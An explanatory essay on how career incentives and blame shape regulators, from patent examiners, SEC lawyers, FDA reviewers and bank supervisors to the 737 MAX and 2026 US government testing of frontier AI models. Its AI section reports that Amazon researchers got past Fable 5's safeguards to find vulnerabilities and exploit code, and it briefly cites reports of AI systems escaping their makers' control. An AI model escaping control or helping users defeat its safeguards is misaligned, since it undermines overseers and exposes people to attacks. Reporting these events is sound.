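The strongest evidence of leniency also comes from the patent office. Inventors usually apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them much more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked about a million decisions to the examiners responsible and to the law firms that later hired some of them. Examiners approved 63 per cent of applications overall, but their approval rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The lower figure adjusts for the examiner's general leniency and the firm's success with other examiners.

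The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not have produced this result by choosing easy files from their favourite firms. But a firm that happened to send an examiner several excellent applications might both win more patents and seem a good place to work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that an examiner might have joined but did not. Examiners' approval rates were 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their later employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

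The favour examiners showed to later employers also varied with the job market, averaging about 16 points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 in weak ones. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near the colleges they had attended, where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference, so loyalty to a home region is unlikely to explain it.

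Later patents cited the extra patents 21 to 27 per cent less often than they cited others, a common sign of lower quality. Examiners also asked future employers for fewer concessions. During a typical review, the shortest main claim grows by about 65 words as the applicant adds limits to what the patent covers. When the firm later hired the examiner, the claim grew by 12 to 14 fewer words.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the hope of a job caused the leniency, although job prospects were not randomly assigned. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone made a deal. Examiners may simply avoid annoying people who might soon review their job applications.

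Analysts at credit rating agencies, who are private employees judging companies' debts, behave similarly. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined. The effect was modest, about a tenth of the usual spread in ratings.

### SEC lawyers who fight harder

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to do the opposite. deHaan and colleagues studied SEC lawyers who brought civil cases over misleading company accounts. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) describes an early version of the study, which covered 336 lawyers and lawsuits from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive, either referring more cases to the Justice Department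 for possible prosecution or naming more chief executives as defendants.

This correlation doesn't show whether the hope of a private job made anyone work harder. Talented, ambitious lawyers may work hard in any job and also get the best offers. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the study measured the incentive to leave, which is difficult to measure because researchers can see where people went but not what they were hoping for. The study also begins late in the enforcement process, so a lawyer could drop a promising investigation as a favour and never appear in the data. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C.*, that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

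### What the next employer can see

Researchers have found both patterns in different agencies. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable depends on the agency or department. A likely reason is that employers in different fields see different parts of an official's work and want different things from it.

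A patent examiner's decision goes to the law firm that filed the application, with the examiner's name on the cover sheet. The firm wants the patent, so it notices and benefits from leniency, while other firms have little reason to notice how well the examiner rejects bad applications. An SEC lawyer argues in open court against the kind of firm that may later offer the lawyer a job. Those firms defend clients against the SEC, and a lawyer who has beaten them knows how the agency builds a case. Many possible employers can see how tough the lawyer is, and toughness is part of what they look for when hiring.

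Both predictions can be true of the same person. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the SEC study did not test whether lawyers treated their own future employers differently. A lawyer could be tough on most defendants but gentler with the clients of one firm. There was a similar pattern at the patent office, where patents from examiners who later left for law firms attracted 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents, except when the applicant was a future or possible employer. Kempf (2015) found that credit analysts who later moved to companies they had rated were more accurate overall but still favoured those companies. An average over all of an official's decisions can therefore hide favours to a few firms.

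Evidence on bank supervisors is broader but less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. About 10 per cent of the sample moved between regulatory agencies and industry each year, counting both directions, according to Cochrane (2014). More people both joined and left the agencies when enforcement was intense. If banks used jobs to reward leniency, departures should have risen when enforcement was relaxed.

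Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, in which banks pay for knowledge of the rules. That would give officials a different bad incentive, to favour complicated rules that make their own knowledge more valuable. But the study tracks flows of workers across states and years, so it cannot show whether the supervisors banks hired had been stricter or more lenient than colleagues who stayed. Banks in trouble may also want more former supervisors because of the same problems that led regulators to pursue those banks.

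### Where FDA reviewers go next

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who later ran the FDA centre that dealt with Elevidys, tracked the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of them left the agency in that period, and 15 of those, or about 27 per cent of all the reviewers studied, went on to work or consult for the drug industry.

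Bien and Prasad wrote that the pattern "raises questions as to whether regulators indefatigably act in the public interest" (Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*). Prasad told The Scientist that the prospect of an industry job might make a reviewer want to be agreeable and "move things through" (*From FDA to Industry*). Their study found no impropriety, but it was not designed to detect leniency. It tracked where reviewers went to work and did not compare their treatment of their future employers' drugs with their treatment of other companies' drugs.

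Such a comparison would be hard to make with only 15 people, and its result isn't obvious. Companies want approvals, as patent applicants do, and they know which reviewers have caused them trouble. But they also need people who can predict the FDA's objections, and a demanding reviewer may be better at that than an agreeable one. Several people also handle each drug review, so a company may find it harder to tell who was responsible for a favorable decision. Reviewers move into industry at a high rate, which gives them a motive to consider their next job, but the rate cannot show whether that motive makes them lenient or strict.

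Banning such moves would also have drawbacks. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of people who began work in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who began in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest, and Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on moving could make it even harder to attract them. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder while biasing some of their decisions, a trade-off they cannot measure with their data. A narrower rule could stop officials from handling a firm's files once they have applied to work there. At the patent office, this rule would miss much of the problem because examiners were also lenient towards nearby firms that never hired them.

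## Why regulators are slow to reverse their own approvals

The fear of blame that makes an official strict before she approves a product also gives her a reason not to withdraw it afterward, because withdrawing it would publicly reveal her mistake. Economists call it forbearance when a regulator fails to act against a product or firm that it knows, or should know, is unsafe.

The official in the earlier example, with blame weights of 0.9 for a false approval and 0.1 for a false refusal, refuses any new product with more than about a 3 per cent chance of being harmful, although the public would accept 20 per cent. Suppose she has approved a product and evidence of danger then arrives. Withdrawing it would certainly embarrass her, and would hurt her a quarter as much as a full scandal. If she leaves a harmful product on sale, there is an even chance that the harm will come to light in time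 to hurt her career. On these numbers, she withdraws the product only once the chance that it is harmful reaches about 53 per cent, but the public would still want her to act at 20 per cent. If the harm were sure to come to light, she would act at 27 per cent.

### Bank supervisors who wait

Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled this behaviour in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), which is about supervisors who decide when to close a failing bank (summarized in Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor, *The Economics of Bank Regulation*, 1995). In their model, the government insures all deposits, so depositors have no reason to watch the bank and the supervisor has to do it. In the first of two periods, the bank's owners choose how much risk to take, and the supervisor can check their choice and demand a safer one. She then sees the bank's remaining capital (the value of its assets minus what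 it owes depositors) and decides whether to close it before it invests again.

Bank owners with little capital left may take a bet that loses money on average, because they keep the winnings and the deposit insurer covers most of the losses. The supervisor should close the bank once its capital is low enough to make such a bet attractive. But, like Leaver's commissioners, she also cares about her reputation, and outsiders judge her ability by what happens to the bank.

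Suppose the bank owes depositors 100 and has assets worth 90. Closing it now would cost the insurer 10. If it stays open, its owners will make a bet with a 30 per cent chance of raising the assets to 120 and a 70 per cent chance of cutting them to 50, so the insurer's expected cost rises to 35. Suppose also that banks get into such trouble 20 per cent of the time under an able supervisor and 60 per cent under a weak one, and that outsiders at first think the two types equally likely. If the supervisor closes the bank, outsiders will put the chance that she is able at 25 per cent. If she waits and the bet fails, their estimate will fall to the same 25 per cent, but later. If the bet succeeds, they will put the chance at about 60 per cent, even if they know that supervisors usually wait. Waiting can therefore help her reputation and can't hurt it, unless people blame her more for the larger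 collapse.

In Boot and Thakor's model, the supervisor closes banks later than the public would want. Bank owners also take more risk in the first period, so the supervisor's leniency does damage even before a bank is in trouble.

One remedy is to take the choice away from regulators. After hundreds of American savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires supervisors to take prescribed steps when a bank's capital falls below specified levels. Regulators have since gained more ways to deal with a troubled bank, which, according to *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), makes it harder to align their interests with taxpayers'.

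### When closing one bank would frighten depositors at others

A regulator can also be right to wait. Closing a bank deprives its customers of its services for a time. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2017) studies how many withdrawals a regulator should tolerate before stepping in, when stepping in is itself wasteful. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) defends a regulator who hides a bank's weakness to protect her own reputation.

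In this model, the regulator has no career to protect and wants only to maximize the economy's total output. She licenses one bank and later a second, and nobody, including her, knows at first how good she is at screening out unsound banks. Deposits are uninsured. If she audits the first bank, finds it unsound and closes it, depositors learn that she licensed a bad bank. They may then refuse to use the second, even though the two banks have no dealings with each other and hold unrelated assets.

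Suppose that, for each dollar invested, closing the first bank recovers 95 cents and leaving it open yields 85 cents on average, so forbearance wastes 10 cents. The second bank would return $1.15 on average, while depositors' safe alternative pays $1. If closing the first bank would scare depositors away from the second but its later failure would not, forbearance is better because it avoids a 15-cent loss to the public. If failure would scare them just as much, forbearance helps only when the first bank survives. With an even chance of survival, the expected gain is 7.5 cents, less than the 10 cents wasted.

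Morrison and White argue that a regulator with a very good reputation should close a bad bank, because depositors will still trust her afterwards. If her reputation is very poor, the banks she licenses are not worth saving. Forbearance, or letting a bad bank stay open, is justified only for a regulator between these extremes, and only if she can keep it secret. But depositors who suspect that she hides bad banks are less willing to use any bank, so Morrison and White favour forced openness for regulators whom the public barely trusts.

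They offer the British bank Northern Rock as an example. Its depositors queued to withdraw their money in September 2007, after the Bank of England announced emergency support. HBOS and RBS later received secret loans and had no such run. But by then savers had seen the government guarantee every deposit at Northern Rock, so they had less reason to panic.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a regulator is keeping quiet to protect the public or itself. In 1984, during a run on the American bank Continental Illinois, the bank's regulator said it knew of no significant changes in the bank's operations. According to Morrison and White, the regulator had known about the bank's problems for some time and had done little about them. Either motive would explain why it did not disclose them.

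Their argument applies to medicines only if withdrawing one drug would make patients stop taking other, sound ones. That could happen with vaccines, but the risk is a weak reason to keep a dangerous painkiller on sale.

### Drugs already on the market

When Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, the FDA office that approved new drugs also had legal authority over them once they were on sale. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, calls this a conflict of interest, because the people with the power to revisit an approval had the least reason to do so. The agency's epidemiologists, who studied injuries among patients, worked in a separate safety office that could do little more than advise.

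FDA staff had complained for decades that the agency was reluctant to revisit its approvals. John Nestor, a medical reviewer, told a Senate hearing in 1963 that past decisions were "sort of sacrosanct". David Graham, the safety officer who testified about Vioxx, said that the division that approves a drug regards it "as its own child" and is typically "the single greatest obstacle to effectively dealing with serious drug safety issues". Both men were in open conflict with their superiors. Carpenter also concedes that the effect of reputation is "difficult to prove".

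Two other explanations fit the same facts. First, the FDA had little power over a company once its drug was on sale. By September 2004, companies had promised 1,191 further studies of approved drugs and had not started 68 per cent of them. The agency could not fine them, and suspending a drug's approval would also have hurt the patients who needed it. Second, Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), describes an agency run by clinical pharmacologists, who trusted randomized trials. According to Melnick's summary of Carpenter's account, they saw epidemiology as an inferior specialty. They might have discounted reports of injuries even if somebody else had approved the drug.

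Melnick adds that the office preferred changing a drug's label to recalling the drug. The blame model would predict this, since the office can address a danger with a new warning without conceding that the approval was wrong. But a new warning may also be the best response when a drug helps most patients and harms a few.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the original reviewers decide whether to reverse an approval. In 1980 a national commission proposed a drug surveillance centre independent of the FDA's reviewers, and several medical academics and journal editors revived the idea after Vioxx. When Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007, it left both approval and surveillance inside the agency's drug centre. The European Union went a little further in 2012, when it set up a separate committee to assess the safety of medicines on sale, though for many drugs that committee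 still reports to the one that recommends approvals.

Full separation could replace slow withdrawals with premature ones. Suppose a separate safety officer has the same blame weights as the official in the first example but no embarrassment to fear, because she did not approve the product. She would withdraw it once the chance of harm passed about 5 per cent, even though the public would want her to wait until 20 per cent. To prevent this, someone would have to hold her responsible for patients who lost a useful drug as well as for those injured by a bad one.

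There is little evidence on how long withdrawals take. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied drugs withdrawn in at least one country between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not shorten consistently over the decades. Some of that delay may be reasonable, because a first report may be a single doctor's suspicion, and a careful regulator would wait for more evidence. The figure also leaves out dangerous drugs that no country withdrew. A better test would compare withdrawal times for drugs whose original reviewers were still in charge when reports of harm arrived with those for drugs whose reviewers had left.

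The case of the drug Makena shows that delay can come from outside the office that made the mistake. The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in 2011 to prevent premature births, but a large trial, reported in 2019, found that it did not work. The drug centre that had approved it proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company contested the proposal and kept the drug on sale until April 2023. Accelerated approval is openly provisional, which probably made the mistake easier to admit. After approval, the law shifts the burden of making the case to the agency, and patients go on taking the drug while the company contests its withdrawal.

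### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new type of airliner is safe before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

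The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. The inspector general and the House transportation committee, which reported in September 2020, both found that key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Because the FAA had deferred to Boeing, it could not fully explain its own approval.

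On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the nose kept pitching down. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of about 45 years, or one every three years on average. The FAA assumed that nearly all pilots would now react correctly, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Little more than four months after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed with 157 people on board.

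| March 2019 | Other regulators | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | |
| 11 | China and Indonesia ground the MAX | Tells other regulators that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 | Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore follow | Sees "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 | Canada follows | Grounds the MAX later the same day |

The FAA said it had been waiting for data. On 13 March it cited evidence from the crash site and new satellite tracking, which showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Canada acted on the same tracking data. Regulators that acted earlier had less evidence but also less to lose, because they had relied largely on the FAA's work when they accepted the MAX. Grounding it exposed the FAA's mistake more than their own.

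The four months before those two days matter more, because the FAA had its own estimate of the danger during that time. The inquiries attribute the delay to wrong assumptions about pilots, information that Boeing did not pass on, and managers who were too close to the company. They did not establish that anyone delayed in order to hide a bad approval. The MAX case fits the theory, but it would also fit a regulator that trusted the manufacturer and was mistaken.

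In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act for it, set penalties for managers who put pressure on them, and required companies to disclose safety-critical systems. The FAA had also taken over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, though it let Boeing resume part of that work in September 2025. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. That decision was much easier than grounding the MAX in 2019, because the fault lay in how Boeing had assembled that aircraft and an inspection could clear the others. Still, the FAA showed that it can act quickly against an aircraft it has certified.

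### Strict before approval, lax afterwards

Schmidt described an FDA that was strict with new drugs, while Nestor and Graham complained about its handling of old ones. Both accounts can be true, so calling the whole agency "cautious" or "captured" would be wrong about half of its work.

The label can also lead to the wrong remedy. After a scandal, legislators tend to demand harsher treatment of officials who approve dangerous products. If the official in the first example faced twice as much blame for a false approval, and twice the embarrassment for a withdrawal, she would refuse new products at a 1.4 per cent chance of harm instead of about 3 per cent. But she would still leave an approved product on sale until the chance reached 51 per cent, barely lower than before. Making prompt withdrawal less embarrassing would lower that withdrawal threshold far more.

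## Who tests AI models for governments, and who decides on release

The US and British government bodies that test AI models cannot approve or refuse them, as the FDA can with drugs. In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department tests frontier models, the most capable ones, and passes its results to other officials. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government. Developers give both bodies access voluntarily. Yet in June 2026 the US government kept new models from two leading companies off the general market for about two to three weeks.

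### The testers and their agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it, observers expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. But it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets access to models through agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since updated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

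Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and removing them shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Testers can also leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them, which the industry calls red-teaming. Capability and resistance to misuse are tested separately because a model can be very good at hacking and also very hard to misuse.

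Experts from other agencies may join an evaluation, and some of the work takes place in classified settings. The developer also learns about problems, but NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. A company could therefore learn of a weakness from CAISI and still release the model without fixing it.

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, also depends on developers' goodwill. The leading developers have let it test models before release, though no law requires them to. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

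### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May for reviewing frontier models, but he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). One dispute was over the length of the review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order that Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days.

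The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out voluntary steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together.

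Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. News reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The order assigns CAISI no job. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, share responsibility for designing the framework and need only consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order also has no provision for a model that does badly. It expressly creates no authority for compulsory licensing or clearance before release, so a developer that disagreed with the government could release its model anyway. But the Commerce Department already had powers over exports, and it used them ten days later.

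### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 carries heavy safeguards and was meant for everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer, and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and repair security flaws. The restrictions on them overlapped with those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
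|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls; Anthropic takes both offline | |
| 24 June | | OpenAI's staff learn that the government wants a staggered release |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations | Preview opens to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 7 July | | Government agrees to a general release |
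| 9 July | | General release |

Government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a range of harmful uses rather than one narrow behaviour. Anthropic believed that the safeguards were substantially stronger than any previous model's.

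The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence.

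The evidence came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise on other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

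Whether the bypass mattered also depends on what the safeguards were for. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to monitor each exchange and block risky ones. As a safety margin, it deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that getting past them does not immediately give a user dangerous help. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's technique stayed within this margin, because the model did only routine defensive work.

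An interested party made that argument, but at least one outsider agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw any factual basis for the government's action (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A cautious official might answer that a narrow bypass can be the first sign of a wider one, and that waiting is riskier with a model this good at hacking than with a weaker one. The government did not publish such an argument or any technical assessment.

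Officials also had a broader and more visible worry, that people could use frontier models to automate serious cyberattacks or speed up work on biological weapons. Sacks, by then co-leader of the president's council of science and technology advisers, attributed the alarm to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he said had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk after it objected to some military uses of AI, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the company had sued. This conflict is one reason the lack of published evidence drew suspicion, though it doesn't prove that the directive was a reprisal.

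Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute that requires a transparent process and technical grounds. Congress has been considering such a power. Anthropic also warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

### What ended the export controls

The government let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return first, though only for selected American organisations. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work had "yielded significant progress". Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

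By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published that assessment.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, describes such commitments as what the company gave in exchange for ending the licence requirement.

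CAISI's tests therefore do not seem to have caused the ban, which was a response to Amazon's report. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, the testers thought well even of the safeguards the government had just treated as inadequate. The tests may have helped to end the ban, but so may the new classifier, the promises or the pressure from customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on foreign access. The department was not persuaded by a way of keeping foreigners out, since Fable 5 came back to users around the world.

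Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the president had disclaimed any power to require approval in an order four weeks earlier.

The episode also showed that there was no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A shared scale would give governments a clearer threshold for acting, but the companies drafting it would be setting a standard for grading their own products.

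### GPT-5.6

The US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its launch. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls it the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

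The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as the company's best yet at cybersecurity. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the critical level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company conceded that such thresholds cannot capture everything people might do with a model, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing Sol in stages.

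OpenAI complied with the request but argued that this sort of process should not become normal, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding who got the newest models without any law, process or oversight.

CAISI then ran an evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reports that Sol's abilities in programming, biology and cybersecurity had drawn scrutiny, and that federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Altman named three officials as part of the approval process: Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. He did not name anyone from CAISI. On 7 July, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026)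 describes as additional testing and meetings, the government agreed to a general release, and the models went on sale two days later.

Testing probably had more influence in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", so somebody in government seems to have found things worth changing. But neither side has published the changes or CAISI's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers caught a serious weakness or asked for minor adjustments to a model that was ready on 26 June. The restriction came before the additional testing, so the results of that testing cannot have prompted it.

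Altman sounded less hostile once the wait was over. He told CNBC that companies wanting to offer powerful models widely have to be confident in their safety claims, or the world will get uncomfortable very fast. He also confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company with the same administration whose officials reviewed its product.

### The unpublished framework

The government's control over early access outlasted both episodes. Constantin (2026), drawing on a CNBC report, writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the government had to approve Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's equivalent list for its Daybreak programme. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two sources said the government was dictating who got access.

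The June order had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House said it was complete. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not release the document, the tests or a starting date. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it would not identify who had seen the document.

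Some details emerged after officials met large technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run. Developers of open models had little chance to comment, because the White House largely left them out of its preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours big companies that have read the rules. By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published, but CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unreleased on 10 September.

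The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since it could show attackers which skills the NSA worries about most. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and who makes the final decision.

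In September Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. His administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply.

### CAISSI's leadership, money and reports

CAISI, the American testing unit, had unstable leadership throughout this period. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and was out after four days, reportedly pushed out by the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned a few months later. In early November the unit still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

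CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million. The companies CAISSI tests have far more resources. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. If each hour cost $1 to $2, the exercise cost the equivalent of 7 to 14 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

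CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. CAISI kept testing systems, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but the public heard about that work mainly from the companies under review. For example, Anthropic has described what CAISI thought of its safeguards. That account may be entirely accurate, and Anthropic would have taken a risk by misquoting a government body with power over its business, but readers cannot compare it with the original.

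### The move towards the White House

Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to help him manage CAISI. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. The Information reported the plan, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there.

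A White House official defended the October plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The GPT-5.6 case gives that explanation some support. Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices raised the concern, a unit in another department did the testing, and three senior officials from different parts of the government took part in the approval. Testers working alongside the decision-makers could explain an ambiguous result directly, and might correct a misunderstanding before it led to a ban. Supporters also hope the move will bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money, which would be useful to it.

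Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings in deference to the technology industry, or let politics decide matters related to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. The critics have not identified a finding that anyone changed, but the reports are unpublished, so outsiders would have trouble spotting one.

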